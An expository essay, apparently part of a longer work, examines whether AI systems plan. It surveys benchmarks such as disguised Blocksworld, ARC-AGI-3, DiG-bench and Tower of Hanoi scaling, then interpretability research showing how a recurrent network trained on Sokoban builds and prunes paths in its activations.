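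In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block or unstack it. The preconditions of the action "stack *x* on *y*" are that the hand is holding *x* and that *y* is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, *y* is no longer clear and the hand is empty.

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A solver that works on either half of the goal while ignoring the other builds a stack it then has to take apart. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A search program finds this plan easily because three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states.

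The disguise replaces every word. In a version from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". Facts get new names too, with "holding" becoming "pain", "clear" becoming "province" and "on top of" becoming "craves". The solver can now "overcome" *x* from *y* only if "pain *x*" and "province *y*" are true, and afterwards "*x* craves *y*" is true. The plan still has the same six steps in the same order.

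Disguising a planning problem by renaming its symbols does not affect a classical planner, a search program that accepts any PDDL problem, because the planner only checks whether symbols match. A system that relies on what people have written about stacking blocks should do worse on the disguised problem. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced such disguises at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on a particular domain.

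### Disguised Blocksworld and its successors

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, gave language models problems whose usual words had been replaced with misleading or random ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading words and 12 of 600 with random words. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, the same group gave GPT-4 the problems in ordinary English without a worked example. It solved 210 of the 600 problems when they kept their usual words, one when the words were misleading and none when they were random. The group concluded that GPT-4's successes came from matching patterns. The problems were small, with at most five blocks and so at most 866 states.

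Training on planning problems did not necessarily help. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a language model that was trained to plan, but not on disguised problems. It produced no valid plans for the disguised test problems, and it tended to ignore the new words and answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld.

The first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did much better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 97.8% on plain Blocksworld, while the best standard language model in September 2024, LLaMA 3.1 405B, scored 62.6%. On the disguised versions, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. So o1-preview could often plan without the familiar words, but far less reliably.

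Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each prompt contained the PDDL files and worked examples from two other domains. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. They also ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per task: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

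| System | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, only four months before GPT-5, solved 20 plain tasks and no disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 11 more plain tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but that is a small lead with one attempt at each task, and Gemini used far more computing power. Even so, Gemini, which was not built as a planner, solved about as many disguised tasks as the best specialised programs.

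Disguising a planning domain works only if the model doesn't recognise it. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified disguised Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (a delivery problem) and Floortile (robots painting a floor) from the structure of the rules, so it may have used what it had learned about them in training. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition explained its high score, the disguise should have lowered the score more in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, the score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

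The scores also hint at Gemini 3.1 Pro's method. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners and then tightens nuts at a gate. Gemini solved all 45 plain tasks and LAMA only 15, but picking up every spanner on the way to the gate always works. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to coordinate their trips and measurements, Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA 34. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, which works for any number of blocks and doesn't require comparing alternatives.

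Some of the score therefore comes from routines that suit a whole domain. A model that recalls such a routine is using a heuristic, but working out a routine from unfamiliar rules is much closer to planning because the model has to predict what the actions will do. Recall seems likely in Blocksworld but less likely in disguised Spanner, where Gemini solved 44 tasks without recognising the domain.

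A lower score on disguised tasks is harder to interpret than a success, because random strings also make a problem harder to read. People would probably make more mistakes with them too. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5's drop from 205 to 152 could mean that it needed familiar words to plan, or that it mixed up the strings. Asking it about single disguised actions would help show which.

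These figures probably understate what models can do now. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. By November, its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had scored 99.09%.

### Games without instructions

A PDDL problem includes its rules, while the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to discover them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what these do or how to win. The games contain no text, numbers or recognisable objects, and they assume only basic knowledge, such as that things persist and can collide. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The Foundation keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones.

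Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a middling successful player needed *h* moves for a level and the model needed *a*, the model scores

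(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a cap a little above human efficiency. Taking twice as many moves as the human player earns 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and a level that the model does not complete scores zero.

The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so any completed level scores at least 4%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.50% overall, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. The table combines launch scores with later ones that ARC Prize lists.

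| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.44% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

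Some of this rise reflects better memory. The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, originally discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives this as the reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the gain to settings that keep the reasoning between moves and summarise old material instead of cutting it off.

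ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two arrangements for a newer model. GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning. At a low reasoning setting, the gap widened to 17.5% against 98.0%. Losing the reasoning behind its last move can make a model look as if it never had a plan. The listed score for GPT-6 matches the result with preserved reasoning, so other scores near the top of the list may also depend on preserving it.

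With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Trial and error is unlikely to explain this, because the Foundation accepted a level only if random play won no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Training on similar games is a more serious alternative explanation. The Foundation found signs of it in an earlier ARC test, which uses static puzzles whose colours are coded as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had not given this code, so the model had presumably been trained on many such puzzles. A company could also train a model on thousands of generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Success on the private games would then show planning under new rules, but only in a familiar kind of game.

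### Finding the rules and planning with them

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% in early 2026. Most of the failures involved wrong ideas about the rules, though the low scores could easily have been mistaken for a failure to plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. GPT-5.5 treated another game as the arcade game Breakout.

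The cause of some failures was unclear. In a game with a container of paint, Opus 4.7 noted by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the pattern in the corner of the screen. It may not have identified this as the goal, or it may have identified the goal but failed to combine the actions.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of planning from failures to discover the rules. It consists of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers gave it a short description of the rules and the winning condition, with no advice on strategy, it won 69. So in 51 games, it could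 plan well enough to win but had not worked out the rules.

However, the same result suggests that the games need only modest planning once a player knows the rules. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the rules but failed 115 of the 360 plain tasks, so its success with the text games doesn't carry over to problems of that size.

The grid format of the ARC-AGI-3 games may also have made them harder for models. Battleday and colleagues translated five of the games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that models can read the grids well enough, citing a version of one game on which Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when it used a purpose-built harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run Python code on the record of past frames, so the model may have relied partly on code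 to read the grids. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 text games, the most of any model that played all of them. The tests ended in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6. They also included Opus 5 running in Prime Agent, a product that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On the 20 hardest text games, Opus 5 did no better in Prime Agent than in a basic harness, so a high ARC-AGI-3 score may not show how well a system discovers rules in other settings.

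### Puzzles of growing size

A model that has learned a general method should be able to apply it to a larger puzzle of the same kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles and reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

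Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at about eight disks, which require 255 moves. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025) replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Malek, Ge and colleagues note in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) that the reply started as a joke and that the language model Claude Opus wrote most of it, but they regard some of its objections as legitimate. One objection is certainly correct, that Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures on impossible puzzles, since six or more pairs cannot cross the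 river in a boat for three. This objection does not apply to the smaller puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

Lawsen also objects that the models had too little room for their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain failures at that size. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

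Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested that explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. They started each new request from the position the previous answer had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so answer length was not the only problem.

Occasional slips could produce much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, seven disks (127 moves) in 28% and nine disks (511 moves) in 0.6%, even though its ability never changed. But slips can't be the full explanation, because a constant rate of slips would not make the first mistake come earlier in a larger puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

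Shojaee and colleagues also put the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. They took this as further evidence of weak reasoning. But a model given the procedure has nothing left to plan, so if its score stays the same, most of its errors probably come from carrying out a long series of moves, which makes the puzzle a poor test of planning. They also supplied a procedure for a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, but that procedure was a search by trial and backtracking, so it saved the models little work.

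The size of a river-crossing puzzle is a poor measure of how much planning it needs. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in about 200 trips. This can be done with a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back to fetch the next, so no actor leaves their own agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of trips work.

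Only part of the original claim still holds, namely that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 made mistakes in long routine sequences and sometimes failed short puzzles with few solutions. The difficulty with length has since proved not to be a fixed limit. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift carrying passengers. That is longer than the 1,023 moves needed for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, though a lift problem is more forgiving because the lift can serve passengers in many orders.

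### Easier puzzles with worse answers

A planner should do at least as well when a puzzle becomes easier. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few characters or words in each to make the answer obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

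They cannot. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two. The original counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by three, and every meeting lowers all three remainders by one (with 0 becoming 2), so the remainders always differ. If all 45 chameleons had one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and their remainders would be equal.

The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. Malek and colleagues found that language models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated reasoning from the original.

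The models might have been unable to solve the easy versions at all, so the researchers rewrote 64 of them with a different story but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so at least some of the failures happened because the familiar wording triggered a memorised solution.

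The newest models in this study were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2025, so it does not show whether the models of late 2026 make the same mistake. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still made a similar one in 2026, when they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout. GPT-6 Astra's almost perfect score suggests that such confusions had become rare by September, at least in the private ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games are designed not to resemble known ones, so the result may not carry over to the altered puzzles, which are as close as possible to familiar puzzles.

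### When the model writes the planner

Lawsen avoided long lists of moves by asking models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy for 15 disks, where the solution has 32,767 moves, but in only a few trials. The models may have recalled the procedure without any planning, since it is a common exercise for programming students.

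GPT-6 Astra's programs are harder to explain as recall. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness where it could write and run code, and it produced search algorithms and planners for individual games. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added the rules of combat and a model of the moving patrols. Another program checked the first program's predictions against what happened in the game. GPT-6 Astra could have learned search algorithms from textbooks, but it had to work out the transition model for this maze from its own observations.

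This counts as planning by the network and its program, since together they meet all the conditions. The combination is also general to the extent that the network can write a new transition model for each new game. But the program does the search, so its success isn't evidence that the network itself can work out the consequences of a series of actions. The network's share of the work may be smaller still. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), language models write Python heuristics for a classical planner.

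Testing an AI system with its tools therefore shows what it could do in practice, but a tester has to remove the tools to find out whether the network itself plans, as Corrêa and colleagues did. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a harness without the code sandbox, so it apparently did not need to write programs to win the games. However, the ARC Prize Foundation points out that a company's model may use tools that the tester cannot see.

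Even without tools, a reasoning model can write down possible moves and their results before it answers, so some of the search may happen in its text. The agents researchers have trained to play Sokoban write nothing, so any search they do has to happen in their activations.

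## Plans inside Sokoban-playing networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A box against a long straight wall can only slide along it, so if no target lies along that wall, the level can't be solved. Mistakes in the five-by-five grid were less serious, since a wrong step only delayed the agent by a move or two.

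The usual rewards can encourage such mistakes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. A heuristic such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" collects the first few points quickly, but a box that arrives too early may block the only way to another target. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

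### A network with no planner built in

Guez and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network could learn to plan from reward alone. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) has no built-in planning machinery, unlike several earlier systems, such as a network shaped like a search tree. It is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the three-by-three patch around that square. The weights are the same everywhere, so a rule learned in one corner applies in all the others. Information mostly travels one square per update, though a summary of the whole board provides a faster route.

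Most later work examines the version called DRC(3,3), which stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times, or three "ticks", before each move. The network therefore performs nine updates in sequence per move. Its memory carries over between moves, so a calculation can continue across several of them. A final block of layers turns the memory into a choice of up, down, left or right.

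Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. After a billion steps it solved 99% of new levels, while three designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. But a plain convolutional network solved 92%, and a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, so success on ordinary levels is weak evidence of planning.

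The harder levels are more informative because Guez and colleagues filtered out many levels that a quick heuristic could solve. A level counts as medium if a small DRC, whose memory they erased after every move, failed it ten times. It counts as hard if a full-size DRC trained on easy and medium levels also failed it ten times. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the following solve rates for networks of this kind. The figures after the arrows are for agents given extra computing time before their first move.

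| Network | Ordinary levels | Medium levels | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99.3% → 99.7% | 76.6% → 81.3% | 42.8% → 49.7% |
| DRC(1,1), one layer run once per move | 89.4% → 92.6% | 28.1% → 33.9% | 7.8% → 9.8% |
| ResNet | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |

On ordinary levels, the ResNet is within two percentage points of DRC(3,3), but on medium levels it is 17 points behind.

Guez and colleagues also tested levels with more boxes than the four used in training. With seven boxes on a board of the same size, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1) and 34% for an earlier system. When they trained the networks on just 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. Rules about particular layouts seem unlikely to carry over so well. A flexible rule for moving one box at a time might, because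 seven boxes would only require applying it more often.

An explicit search program that used a small DRC to suggest moves still solved more of the hard levels than a larger, nine-layer DRC playing without search. The search program solved 94% in ten hours, while the larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Thinking steps and walking in circles

A search program usually performs better with more time. To test whether the network does too, researchers repeatedly show it the opening position and ignore its chosen moves for a set number of "thinking steps". Six steps raise DRC(3,3)'s solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points (see table). Beyond 16 steps, the benefit shrinks slightly.

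Taufeeque and colleagues found that the extra time tended to help with levels that have long solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with the six thinking steps, its usual mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time therefore seems to prevent the greedy mistakes that Sokoban's rewards encourage.

The agent also gets extra thinking time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of those early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in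 at least 60% of levels.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that these cycles are mere confusion. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could also choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the networks stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed about the same. Training had apparently rewarded delay itself, and in the original game the networks could delay only by walking.

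This behavioural evidence does not show what the network computes in the extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* came from the research organisation FAR.AI, which announced it on the Alignment Forum in *Pacing Outside the Box*. A reader there asked what ruled out the simpler explanation that more ticks just let the network extract more complex features from the position, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The objection is fair, because a deeper stack of heuristics could also benefit from time and avoid early mistakes.

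### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and looked for a plan in its memory. They guessed that such a network would store its plan square by square, so they defined two labels for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event doesn't happen again. The correct labels are known only once the episode is over, so a probe that reads them earlier is reading a prediction.

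The probes succeeded using only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square where it will happen. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with an arrow missing. A similar probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

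To watch a plan develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks to compute. Over those ticks, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. This doesn't show that the plans became more correct, because they were compared with the agent's later actions rather than with a solution. But the closer match and the higher solve rate after thinking steps together suggest that the network uses the time to complete its plan.

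The agent's plans also improved faster while it was walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues scored the decoded plans with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and false arrows. The average score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matched moments outside cycles, so the agent tended to delay when its plan was poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points elsewhere.

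Bush and colleagues then edited the plan, using the probes' vectors to steer the agent from its usual short route onto a longer one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested edits to the agent's own path on 200 levels and edits to a box's path on 200 levels. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's path | Random vectors |
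|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% success rate for redirecting boxes is more convincing than the 98.8% for redirecting the agent. In layer 3, the success of random vectors at redirecting the agent varied so much (a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets) that at least one set must have worked most of the time. Presumably a strong enough disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it, leaving only the long route. Random vectors almost never redirected a box in layer 3, so the probe's vectors must have carried specific information about where the box should go.

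The network was also easy to steer in these levels, because both routes led to a solution. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan only at the square where the box or agent was standing. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's next action as intended in 49% of cases, but editing the agent's direction did so in only 7%. They suggest that edits failed because the unedited rest of the plan contradicted them. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

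Many of the failed edits would have trapped a box. The success rate for boxes rose from 49% to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious trap. An agent that rejects a push because it would make the level unsolvable is doing something like evaluation, the condition for planning that is hardest to test. But a simple heuristic against pushing boxes against walls would rule out many of the same pushes.

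The probes and edits provide strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but much less evidence that it compares alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to find the value of each plan with a trained probe and failed. The benefit of thinking steps also did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. It might instead keep improving one plan with heuristics.

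### How a path grows

Researchers can use probes to detect a plan, but not to learn how the network makes it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the weights of DRC(3,3). Each layer of this network stores 32 numbers for each square, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. The researchers found that they could interpret single channels directly, so they no longer needed probes. In one channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

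The three layers have 96 channels. Of these, 59 are "path channels", of which 20 hold box moves, 10 hold agent moves and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mark things such as targets, hold the next move, or have no clear meaning. Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term, covering moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

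To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current picture and the remaining memory. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could reflect the larger number of path channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

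The network builds its paths with kernels. A kernel is a table of weights that determines how much each square in a three-by-three patch contributes to the new value of the middle square. In the channel for pushes to the right, one kernel passes activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour. This matches the game, where a box pushed right arrives on the next square and could continue from there. Another kernel passes activation to the left, because a box that has to be pushed right from a square could have arrived from the square to its left. The network can therefore extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target.

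A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 8. To reach it, the box must move right from each of the squares 1 to 7. The network first detects the box and the target, and sets the "push right" channel to 1 on square 1 and on square 7, next to the target. Suppose that each update gives a square the largest of three values: its present value, 0.8 times its left neighbour's value and 0.8 times its right neighbour's value. (The real network adds contributions and passes them through gates that limit their size.)

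| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After 2 updates | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After 3 updates | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

After three updates, the two ends have met and the path through the corridor is complete. Extending the path only forwards from the box would have taken five updates. The kernels would also push activation past the ends of the path, but the channels that mark targets and boxes prevent this by adding negative values there.

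Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.

The same kernels remove paths that fail. Suppose square 5 is a wall and a path from the box has reached square 4, with values of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 on squares 1 to 4. The network assigns the wall a negative value, say −1, and the kernel that points left passes 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 to square 4. Added to the 0.51 already there, this gives −0.29, so square 4 drops out of the path. The next update passes a negative value to square 3. The path keeps disappearing in this way, starting from its blocked end, and another route can replace it.

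Taufeeque and colleagues watched this happen in a 20-by-20 level. A path that started at the target went up, turned, and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back to the fork, where the network extended a path in another direction and reached the box. When they forced the values near the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

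The network uses its short-term channels to choose between routes. Where a box could go either down or right, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the more active one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the network's activations at first, and then the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

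The remaining steps turn a box's path into a move. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one set of kernels copies the "push down" path into an agent channel, shifted up one square. The agent's channels also find a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the final layers read it. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for box moves, they changed the agent's next action as intended in 86% of cases. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked in more than 98% of cases.

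This account answers most of the forum reader's objection. More ticks do let the network compute more complex features, but here those features are paths, and each tick extends, connects or removes them. A deeper network without recurrence could do the same with the same kernels. Whether the computation is planning depends on what the layers compute, and recurrence only makes that computation easier to repeat.

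The main analysis covers a single network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four others trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic labelling method, they found short-term and long-term path channels in all of them, along with similar kernels for extending paths. Most also had the pattern in which directions suppress each other. The ablation figures come only from the first network. All five networks have the same design, so a different kind of network might solve Sokoban in another way. Bush and colleagues found evidence of plans in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, but nobody has described its weights in comparable detail.

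### Does the network compare plans?

Evidence from the weights partly changes the earlier conclusion about search. The network does hold two candidate routes at once, drop routes that run into walls, and end up with just one. It is still unclear whether it chooses routes based on their predicted results.

To find out how the network chooses between routes, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished ones into its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally it picks short routes because they need fewer updates and so connect first, and it doesn't seem to compare lengths.

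The Sokoban network can still count as searching even though it doesn't compare the lengths of complete routes. Breadth-first search, which the best agent in the five-by-five grid used, doesn't compare them either, but returns the first route that reaches the goal. The Sokoban network does something similar from both ends of the route at once, favoring straight lines, and its paths take account of walls they have not yet reached. This is planning in the sense used here, at least for the route of a single box.

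The hard part of Sokoban is usually deciding which box to move first and which target to leave open for later. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network does this. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, but they don't explain when it switches. A slight change to an obstacle or to the agent's position can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The network may well combine a real path-finding algorithm with heuristics for ordering the boxes and avoiding traps. It solves 43% of hard levels, which is consistent with those heuristics failing often.

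### Larger boards and different rules

The kernels are the same for every square, so they should also work on a larger board. DRC(3,3) can't play on a larger board unmodified, because its final layers accept only ten-by-ten boards, including the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers, which have about 800,000 weights, with a much simpler readout that works on boards of any size. On medium levels, the readout chose the same action as the original layers 77.9% of the time.

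With this readout and no further training, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. From a public collection, it solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted the original size (45%), 38 of 203 that were too large in one dimension (19%) and 64 of 484 that were too large in both (13%). The decline doesn't measure the effect of size alone, because larger levels also tend to be harder in other ways.

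A simpler test separates size from difficulty. In a zigzag level, the network has to push a box along a winding corridor, with almost no decisions to make. It solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. Memorised patterns for small boards would be a reasonable explanation if these scores were the only evidence.

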